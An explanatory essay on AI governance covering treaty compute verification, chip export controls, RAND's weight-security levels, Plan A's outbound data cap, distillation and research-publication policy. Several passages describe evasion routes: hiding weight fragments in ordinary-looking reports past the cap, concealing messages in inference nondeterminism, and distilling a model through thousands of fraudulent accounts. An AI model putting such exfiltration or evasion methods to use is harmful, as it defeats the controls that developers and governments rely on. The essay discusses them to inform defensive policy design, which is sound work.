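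Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is being used for, and companies will not let foreign inspectors read their model weights, code or customers' messages to find out. A verification system therefore has to show something narrow, such as whether a site is training a new model, without revealing anything else.

The most complete design comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by MIRI. It works in four steps:

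1. Devices on the network cables record everything that enters or leaves the AI servers.
2. The devices turn each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the records.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner must load the matching records into a sealed computer on the site.
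4. That computer repeats the calculation, compares the results and gives only an answer that both sides agreed on in advance, such as "approved model".

The owner cannot substitute an innocent-looking record afterwards, because its hash would not match. The design also does not need a digital chip that both countries trust, because each side uses equipment it trusts and the two cross-check the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for the recording device.

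The last step works only if repeating a calculation gives exactly the same result. AI systems often seem to vary slightly from run to run, and a cheating owner could blame a mismatch on this variation or hide messages in it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that inspectors can reproduce the results of modern software down to the last bit if they know certain details of how it ran.

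Random checks can catch a large violation even if they cover very little of the work. If inspectors check a share *s* of all calculations and a cheat runs *n* forbidden ones, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

Checking one calculation in a thousand would give a more than 99 per cent chance of catching a cheat who ran 5,000 forbidden ones. A large training run would be very hard to hide because it takes far more calculations than that. But the same checks would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a single forbidden request to an approved model. Cankaya wants the system to detect forbidden uses too, including help with biological weapons, and considers them the hardest violations to catch. The provider has to screen every request to stop a lone attacker who needs only a few answers.

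Measuring a site's electricity use would be much simpler, since busy chips draw more power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing such measurements could miss. For Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times the declared capacity, so power readings alone might not rule out any hidden computing. A cheat who kept energy use at the expected level could hide at least 41 per cent of declared capacity. Under the strictest conditions, which include letting inspectors repeat the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent. If that result held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the cheat could hide the equivalent of 5,900 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days.

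Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Cankaya hopes to build the system from ordinary parts, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the AI hardware, and asks experts to point out mistakes in the draft. Plan A allows one or two years to prepare its verification technology. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and setting up new government research programmes. Until the technology is ready, MIRI would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Negotiators would also need a procedure for false alarms, because a faulty chip and a deliberate violation can produce the same mismatch.

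### Keeping chips and rented computing from outsiders

American export rules already require sellers to find out who will use their chips. According to an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, customers must show a business record from before October 2022, to rule out newly created shell companies, and confirm where their money comes from and who ultimately owns them. Astral Codex Ten reports that the United States added requirements in January 2026 for chipmakers to check their customers as thoroughly as banks do, prove that those customers check their own customers, and certify that the chips are physically secure.

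Enforcement is weakest further down the supply chain. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds that gaps remain despite recent guidance on warning signs among resellers and distributors, and calls for stronger checks on these middlemen. Resellers inside China face less legal risk because selling the restricted chips is legal there.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. In one method, a server at a known location measures how quickly the chip replies, which gives the maximum distance the chip could be from the server. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that this method is ready for large-scale use and that on-site audits could cover chips with no internet connection. Location checks would make smuggling harder, but they would not reveal whether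 a customer in another country was using the chips remotely.

Remote use of chips is the larger gap. Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips located in other countries, subject to restrictions on their use and checks against sanctions lists. The American House Select Committee on the CCP found that China uses the cloud to get around the controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how much computing China uses, or for what, unless cloud companies are required to identify their customers.

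Renting could also suit a smaller group that wanted to train a model. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a single H100 about 556,000 hours, which would cost about $1.1 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The group would have no hardware for investigators to find. Checking identities would deter some of these customers, but a provider also needs to notice when a customer's total use approaches a limit. If the customer spreads the work across several providers, none of them will see the total unless they share records. MIRI's draft partly solves this by requiring monitoring of the data centres themselves, so that inspectors can detect a forbidden run regardless of who is paying for it.

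### Whether every country has to join

A treaty that needed every country's consent would probably never start. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies would be enough, because it would control the supply of AI chips. American companies design most of these chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory the chips need. Countries outside the coalition could not replace their chips as these wore out or became obsolete, while countries that joined would get access to monitored computing.

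The argument is persuasive about the supply of new chips, provided China joins. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a report that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, which would provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity of its American competitors' output. If the country with the strongest reason to build its own chips is that far behind, a smaller country has little chance of catching up soon. But China already has many chips, both legal and smuggled. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

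Governments may also weaken the controls for commercial reasons. The United States has decided to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that the sales help those companies train frontier models in the short term without reducing China's efforts to replace American chips. If China later joined an agreement, inspectors would have to find those chips as well.

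MIRI compares its coalition to the one against nuclear proliferation, and cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. A similar failure could be worse with AI, because a country that trained a dangerous model could publish the weights and give the capability to everyone. A coalition can delay this and make it less likely without including every country, but it needs every country that holds many chips.

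### If a new method needed few chips

Every control described so far would fail if someone discovered how to train a dangerous model on ordinary computers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A thinks this will probably happen if researchers can freely share their ideas, and wants legal restrictions on spreading them. Another commenter doubts it will happen, estimating that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If that is right, a group with few chips would struggle to make these advances or benefit from them. One of the plan's authors is open to stricter limits on research if they become politically possible, but worries that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

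For now, ordinary devices are a poor substitute for AI chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest training run spread across several sites reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, and even that used specialised chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers. It would consider taxing or redesigning consumer chips if production were on course to double. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, excludes consumer chips but calls for more research on whether they could be used to break the rules.

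These comparisons are with a frontier that keeps moving, but an attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack. If the computing needed to reach a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a run with 0.1 per cent of today's frontier computing could match today's best model in a little over six years, even if scattered training never grew larger. A single discovery like the transformer would shorten that by nearly two years.

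## Protecting model weights from theft

Controls on chips make it hard to train a dangerous model, but a thief who copies the weights of a finished model doesn't need to train one. RAND's (2024) study of how to secure weights found that the thief would then need only the computing power to run the model, which costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so, and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

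Running a stolen model need not take much hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored could hold 1.28 terabytes. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only one terabyte.

Refusals, logs and bans all depend on the provider's control of the model, so someone with a stolen copy can evade all three, and the provider cannot recall the copy. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

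Plan A predicts that a theft of model weights would greatly speed up covert projects and raise the risk of misuse. A government with a small stock of hidden chips would struggle to train a frontier model, but stolen weights would give it a finished one, which could then help with research on the next. Plan A considers neither danger necessarily fatal, and says strong security will probably become essential once AI matches top human experts. That is rather late for preventing misuse, because a model can help with a biological or cyber attack well before it matches the best experts at everything.

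### RAND's five security levels

After interviewing about 30 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels. Each is meant to stop stronger attackers than the level below it and includes all of that level's measures.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
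| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption in transit, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, insiders | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while in use, four independent layers |
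| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world, supervised access for everyone, safeguards equal to those for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

RAND says that a system at any of the first four security levels can "likely" stop the attackers that level is designed for, but only that a system at the highest level, SL5, could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers. An SL5 attacker may have the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

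SL3 should keep out a terrorist group that attacks a developer directly. But a state that gets past SL3 could pass the weights to allied groups or lose them to another thief, so keeping a model from terrorists also requires defending it against states. These include small states such as North Korea. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations.

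RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that made the theft a priority. In 2024, RAND itself judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Where developers stand

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that developers do not publicly state which security level they have reached. The speaker added that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would not meet even SL2.

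The industry is planning for SL5 as a goal for the end of the decade. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* with engineers from leading AI companies, and they thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for contributing. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor to keep their memory private, and chipmakers do not design for an attacker who can physically tamper with the hardware. On that timetable, a model trained in early 2027 would lack SL5 protection for at least its first year.

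Anthropic gave the most recent account of its own security in Amodei's November essay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar ones. It is also replacing outside software with its own, a step towards RAND's SL5 rule that software come only from the organisation itself or an extremely reliable supplier.

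Amodei also reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and said that AI was finding them on this scale across the industry. The figure does not show how many of the flaws could have led to the weights or how many remain. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, on the day the company announced that it was too dangerous for the public. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the case suggests that access controls can fail just when a model attracts the most attention.

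### Anthropic's delayed training run

A developer can also protect a future model by training it later, because nobody can steal weights that do not exist yet. Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve both the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and WPXI reports that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

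The delay does little to slow AI development overall, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland belongs to the group that wrote Plan A and wants a much longer slowdown. The delay could still be worthwhile for security if it means the defences are ready before the weights exist, but it does not protect the weights Anthropic already holds.

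Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining begins, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough. There is some evidence beyond Amodei's word. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors about the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, and said the purpose was to guard against theft of its weights. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay.

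The objection is right about the dates, but it matters more whether the weights are now harder to steal. Outside specialists could test that by trying to steal them, as RAND recommends from SL4 upwards. Evaluators working inside the company could then check that it had fixed the weaknesses the specialists found. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give evaluators roughly the access of an employee, but thezvi finds that they have given less in practice, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

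### Plan A's cap on outgoing data

Plan A separates the data centres where companies develop models from those that run models for the public. Research data centres train new models and run experiments, while inference data centres run only approved models.

In a research data centre, the weights go into a sealed database along with other sensitive material, including some of the training data. No human, including the company's staff, can view its contents directly. Code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning go into another database, and outside researchers or members of the public can request information from it. Everything they receive leaves through a channel that carries about 1 megabyte per second. Users bid for space on the channel, and a copy of everything that leaves goes into a free public record.

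The cap works because weights are large and most research findings are small. The time a thief needs is:

Time = size of the weights ÷ (capacity of the channel × share the thief can use)

Sending one terabyte (10¹² bytes) over the channel at its full capacity of 10⁶ bytes per second would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. A thief who could use only 1 per cent of that capacity would need a hundred times as long.

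| Share of the channel used | 1 terabyte of weights | 10 terabytes of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 days | 116 days |
| 10% | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 3.2 years | 32 years |

If a thief took the whole channel for 12 days, everyone else who wanted to use it would notice. A thief is more likely to hide pieces of the weights inside reports that look ordinary. Because the record of reports is public, anyone can search it for hidden data, but an accomplice could also download it like everybody else and collect the pieces without contacting the thief.

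The cap therefore slows theft, which helps only if someone is looking for it. A theft that took three years would normally yield an outdated model. But Plan A would pause AI capability in the mid-2030s, and a stolen model stays close to the frontier during a pause. The theft would also take less time if the model were smaller, or if several research sites each had their own channel.

A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, since a terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Preventing that requires guards, searches and locked hardware. RAND's experts argued heatedly about network caps. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would seriously hamper legitimate work. Plan A's cap is easier to justify than most because it applies to research sites, which need to send out little besides reports.

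### Moving the weights to where people use them

The weights have to leave the research site because the inference data centres cannot run a model without them. Delivering a 10-terabyte model at 1 megabyte per second would take nearly four months. Plan A therefore allows a separate high-capacity route for weights, which the cap does not protect.

Thiergart and colleagues would send large transfers on encrypted storage devices instead of over a network. They would allow only slower connections between sites, each protected by two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data. They are unsure whether even this would keep a long-distance connection safe from a state. Carrying encrypted drives under guard is slow, but a thief who seized one would still need the key, and a regime that releases a few new models a year could accept the delay.

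After delivery, each inference site has its own copy of the weights and has to send answers to the public all day. If a billion people each received 1,000 words a day, or about 6 kilobytes, the answers would total about 70 megabytes per second. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in four hours. A limit on outgoing data low enough to prevent theft would therefore also keep the service from running.

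Plan A instead allows only verified output from an approved model to leave these sites. The checks that inspectors could use to verify a treaty would help enforce this rule. If repeating a calculation must give exactly the same output, down to the last bit, a thief has almost no room to hide stolen data in that output. But random checks would not be enough, because the site would have to catch hidden data before it left.

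RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a site built to protect model weights from theft, with links that carry data in only one direction and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND says such a site could be built today with proven technology. However, the software is fixed, connections are limited and few people may enter, so RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Plan A would give the whole world access to frontier AI, and nobody has yet shown that such a design can serve so many people. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers training and a company's internal use of its models on a network with no outside connections, so it does not show this either.

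### Employees and others with access

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that spies might apply for jobs under false identities and that outsiders might pressure employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a major source of risk. But RAND's security levels cover insiders only from SL3 up, so a company that meets only SL2 may still lose its weights to a disgruntled engineer, even if it is well defended against outsiders.

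Vetting is the earliest defence. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five grades by what they can access. The lowest grade gets basic background checks, while investigators interview employees in the top two grades and their references. Monitoring also becomes stricter with each grade, and restrictions can continue after a person leaves. The draft calls this the strongest feasible private substitute for government security clearances, but leaves open whether any private substitute is good enough. Vetting is harder still under a joint regime, because each side would have to admit inspectors chosen by a rival government. Plan A's rule that no human can view the weights is particularly valuable there because it does not depend on the inspectors' honesty.

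Dividing authority limits what one dishonest or frightened person can do. The SL5 draft requires two people to approve critical operations on the most capable models and prohibits anyone from working alone in areas that hold protected information. A thief would then have to recruit or deceive a second person.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND proposes giving most researchers software that lets them work with a model but not copy it, so that hundreds of people at a company can study the model while very few are able to steal it.

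RAND's SL1 includes a log of access, and SL2 extends logging to every sensitive interaction. At SL3, staff and software also monitor the logs for unusual behaviour, and at SL4, hardware protects the logs so that an intruder cannot erase them. Logs deter employees who expect to stay in the country and keep their careers, but they have less effect on a spy who plans to leave. Discovering a theft the next morning also does not recover the weights. Approvals and physical barriers therefore have to stop the weights from being copied, and the logs are used to check whether they did.

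RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret. It warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic organisations. A treaty that relied on each government to guard its companies' models would not protect those models from the government itself.

### Copying a model through its answers

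Distillation lets a customer copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. It requires only ordinary access to the service, so a provider cannot block it completely without closing the service. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the customer controls its weights and decides which safeguards, if any, to include.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could easily reach. RAND's SL3 limits how many requests one set of login details can make, but this achieves little when a customer can open thousands of accounts, so the provider has to recognise that the accounts belong together. OpenAI made a similar accusation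 against DeepSeek that month, in a memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

These reports are stronger evidence that distillation was attempted than of its effects. The companies were accusing competitors, and they identified them from internal records that outsiders cannot examine. The number of exchanges also does not show what the other models learned. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, but a small set of well-chosen answers may improve a model more than a large set of routine ones.

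ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. The difference of about seven months is a rough upper limit on the benefit of preventing distillation, because it includes much besides distillation, such as copying methods that American companies have already proved, buying similar training data, and learning algorithmic secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a person can pass on some of these secrets in a short conversation.

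ChinaTalk also argues that if American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Delaying general release also delays copies without safeguards, because a model that only a few vetted customers can use is much harder to distil than one that anyone can query. Misuse classifiers also help, because a distiller cannot train directly on dangerous answers that the model never gave. They probably do less to stop a distiller from copying general skill in programming or scientific reasoning, which an attacker could later use for harm.

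## Deciding how much AI research to publish

Protecting the weights of one model does not protect the knowledge needed to make another. Weights can fill terabytes, but an improved training method may fit in a few pages or in a researcher's memory. A regime that controls AI development therefore needs a policy on publishing research. Outsiders need to see the research to judge whether a company's safety claims are true, but people who want to train a model without safeguards can learn from it too.

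### Four policies for the leading projects

Plan A's authors compare four policies. The last column gives their estimates of how much progress in algorithms would leak.

| Policy | What leaves the research data centre | Who sees the methods | What a malicious actor gains | Algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all algorithms, code and documentation; weights go only to the sites that serve the public | Everyone | The methods, without the weights or much of the training data | About 67% |
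| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, weights for the public service, and researchers going home | Researchers and auditors on site; the public sees redacted reports | Whatever a researcher remembers and passes on | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Weights for the public service | Researchers and auditors, who may not leave | Very little without a breach | About 14% |
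| No large-scale AI research | No new methods or models | Nobody, because the work stops | Methods already known, and the results of small experiments | No estimate |

Plan A recommends total research transparency, which goes well beyond publishing papers. Any member of the public could buy computing time in the research data centres and experiment on unfinished models there. This access would need careful limits, because someone could fine-tune an unfinished model to answer dangerous questions and take the answers away. The cap of 1 megabyte per second on outgoing data makes it slow to steal weights, but a page of text takes up only a few kilobytes. The public record would then hold a copy of the answers for everyone else. Plan A would keep the AI systems at these sites under strict controls and hold back a small amount of sensitive information. Both measures would have to cover dangerous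 answers as well as weights.

Under filtered transparency, the public could learn almost everything or almost nothing, depending on how much the auditors redact. Algorithmic security requires the most trust in the people on site. One author expects the outside world to receive only a periodic one-bit signal meaning "continue" or "stop". Outsiders could not check the safety claims or find out whether the people inside were misusing the models.

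A ban on large-scale research, similar to MIRI's halt, avoids this problem because inspectors only need to check the chips, without seeing any algorithms. In *AI 2040*, the two governments adopt such a ban for about six months in 2029.

### How much the leaks would matter

The percentages are very rough guesses from people who say they are not security experts and who invite those who are to make their own forecasts. Some progress does not leak even under total transparency, because it comes from large training datasets that stay internal.

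One of the authors also assumes that 10 per cent of the weights would leak under total transparency, 1 per cent under filtered transparency and 0.1 per cent under algorithmic security. If half of AI progress comes from algorithms and data and the other half from computing power, the share of all progress that a covert project could use is:

Leaked progress = 0.5 × algorithms leaked + 0.5 × weights leaked

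This gives about 38, 24 and 7 per cent.

A state with hidden chips would gain a lot from better methods. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, and the leak estimates apply evenly to this progress. After five years, leaked methods would have cut a covert project's computing needs about 40-fold under total transparency, 13-fold under filtered transparency and twofold under algorithmic security. Plan A aims to make these numbers much smaller by deliberately slowing algorithmic progress. Under Plan A, companies would improve their models mainly by using more computing, or by methods hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training tasks.

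A terrorist group that could not train a frontier model even with perfect instructions gains little from published methods, but it could do great harm with stolen model weights. The risk from such a group therefore depends less on whether algorithms leak than on whether weights do, and weights are assumed to be ten times as likely to leak under total transparency as under filtered transparency.

### The case for openness

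Plan A accepts the leaks because it considers bad regulation a greater concern than covert projects. Regulators will have to decide which training methods are safe, and at present most experts who have seen the evidence work for the companies the rules would restrict.

Even evaluators invited by AI companies see less than they need. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a member of METR's staff, describes how METR assessed the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Every question had to have an obvious connection to that risk, so METR could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the blogger compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could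 discuss all the evidence, and many new considerations came up once they could talk to more of their peers.

The account is first-hand, but it concerns loss of control. The case for openness is weaker for misuse. Public records would help outsiders check how a company had tested its safeguards, but a full description of a misuse classifier would also help people get past it.

Publishing research does not guarantee that anyone will check it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten published papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. A government that chose openness so that research could be scrutinised would probably also have to pay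 people to scrutinise it.

Openness might also slow the race between companies, because a company that has to share each new method at once gains little by finding it first. For example, developers can now often read a model's reasoning, which helps them notice when something is wrong. A company might give that up for a more capable model if it could keep the advantage to itself, but it would have less reason to if every competitor could copy the change. Mandatory sharing would also weaken the incentive to pay for safety research, so Plan A suggests subsidies. Even with sharing, the race might not stop, because many researchers want to make discoveries regardless of profit. Google, for example, published the transformer, and its competitors built their businesses on it.

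A public record of training would also make it much harder for a company or government to build a hidden loyalty into a model. But if companies had to publish every result, they might avoid safety studies that could embarrass them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, used to think that openness was bad because it would intensify the race. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he explains that he changed his mind because rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and foreign spies will probably learn whatever is kept from the public. Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

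The essay recommends a compromise in which the public would know what the newest systems can do and companies would publish their arguments that the systems are safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers could test the models under heavy monitoring, but terrorists would not get the weights. Kokotajlo estimates that such measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety claims. The compromise would provide much of the scrutiny intended under Plan A, but it would help imitators less because companies would not have to publish their training methods.

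### When a discovery becomes public before anyone can ban it

*AI 2040* gives an example of the main drawback of total transparency. In its scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning on the job from small amounts of data in 2031. Companies and non-profits around the world notice it quickly because the research is public. American experts want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators do not. The two countries' leaders bargain and threaten each other until they agree to prohibit it.

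A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario welcomes open research but objects that the agreement has no procedure for settling such disputes. Two governments that have made their economies vulnerable to each other would want to know the rules before signing.

The ban also leaves a risk of misuse because it comes after publication. The known companies would have to stop, but anyone who had saved the results could continue on hidden chips. Even according to the scenario, the discovery would benefit covert projects. Governments can relax secrecy later, but they cannot withdraw a method once people have copied it. A short delay before publication would give both governments time to decide, and outsiders could still examine most of the research soon after the companies produced it.

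### The case for secrecy or a ban

MIRI would stop much of this research altogether. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of training models outside monitored sites or evading the computing limits;
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

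An international body would divide this work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody may fund, host, supervise, teach or publish. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think these are necessary.

The draft is better designed to prevent superintelligence than misuse. It encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general abilities. A narrow AI tool for designing biological molecules could therefore remain legal even if it helped someone make a weapon. Preventing misuse as well would require a separate rule for such tools.

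Some critics of Plan A want to restrict knowledge as well as computing. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects someone to find a way to train dangerous models on ordinary computers. The commenter proposed limiting advanced AI research to people with security clearances and making it a serious crime to disclose the results. Under this proposal, American and Chinese officials would always be present in each other's laboratories. The commenter cited long-standing American restrictions on nuclear and military radar research, and argued that the main benefit would be a drastic slowdown in AI research.

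Lukas Finnveden asked what keeping the method secret would achieve if both governments knew it. Either one could secretly use it to build a superintelligence, so the agreement would be no more stable than before. Finnveden suggested that secrecy might still allow more time for safety research or prevent "lone wolf misuse". The commenter mainly wanted more time, and expected human extinction within three years even if only the two governments had a very efficient method.

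The answer about lone wolves is more persuasive for preventing misuse. If Washington and Beijing both know a secret method, secrecy restrains neither of them, but it keeps the method from individuals and groups that no treaty could bind. Secrecy would help most with a method that works on a few ordinary chips, since outsiders could not use one that needs a giant data centre.

Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say to each other would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety claims. The commenter doubted that more publications would persuade people unconvinced by the existing evidence.

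The disagreement stems partly from different goals for a regime. Under Plan A, development of new models would continue, so someone would have to judge each one, and public information improves those judgments. The commenter would prefer to stop all new models, which would leave much less for the public to judge.

### What earlier secrecy achieved

The best historical argument for withholding a single result comes from the early research on the atomic bomb. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount that physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld several papers before the American government required secrecy. One paper showed that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to run a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding the paper would have achieved little if the Germans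 had measured correctly.

Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. The only court to rule directly on this "born secret" doctrine did so in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb. The court blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar material.

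Nuclear secrecy also had the advantage that a bomb requires rare materials and large facilities as well as a design. Chips play a similar role in AI, but only as long as training a dangerous model takes many of them.

Encryption is a closer comparison because it is also software that people can copy. Until 1996, American rules treated it as a military export. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as an academic project and sued over the requirement that he get a licence to share it. A district court agreed that the requirement violated his freedom of speech. The case set no binding precedent, so it is still unclear how far American law protects software as speech.

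According to Mark and Scher, a law that classified AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it happens. American courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. To defend one, the government has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated that AI could cause destruction on that scale. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence that AI agents can do harm, but the government would have to show that publishing a particular paper would cause such harm. A paper about cheaper training would rarely meet this test, because a reader would still need chips, data and time.

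Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. If they are right, American regulators could block the release of a model's weights more easily than the publication of a paper explaining how to train it. Companies can keep their methods secret without raising this legal problem, and scientists can agree on limits among themselves. At the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, biologists adopted voluntary guidelines on combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out some especially dangerous experiments.

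### How inspectors might verify a research ban

A ban on research is easier to write than to check. Scher and colleagues estimate how many people inspectors might have to consider:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | 1 million |
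| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

Interviewing the 5,000 company researchers once a year would take about 20 interviews each working day, which is manageable. Adding everyone who attends the conferences would raise this to about 280 a day. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and each researcher's own government could observe to prevent abuse. Governments would also track where these researchers work. In the 1990s, an international centre set a precedent by giving former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

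In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to support a ban and judges whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising for finding secret projects. Rewards could encourage people to come forward. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A researcher who exposed a government project might also need asylum, with guarantees that cover their family.

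Known AI companies would face closer checks. Software could scan their code and experiment logs for signs of forbidden work and show inspectors only the suspicious results, which would protect trade secrets. Permanent auditors could work on site, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Researchers in sensitive areas might also have to submit papers for review before publication.

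Inspectors could also check approved training runs for methods developed in secret. A cheat might develop a new method on a small hidden cluster, then need a large monitored data centre to use it at full scale. Inspectors or their software would compare the code for each run with the methods known before the ban. An unfamiliar method that could advance frontier AI would be evidence of illegal research. This check would fail if the cheat had enough hidden chips to avoid monitored sites altogether.

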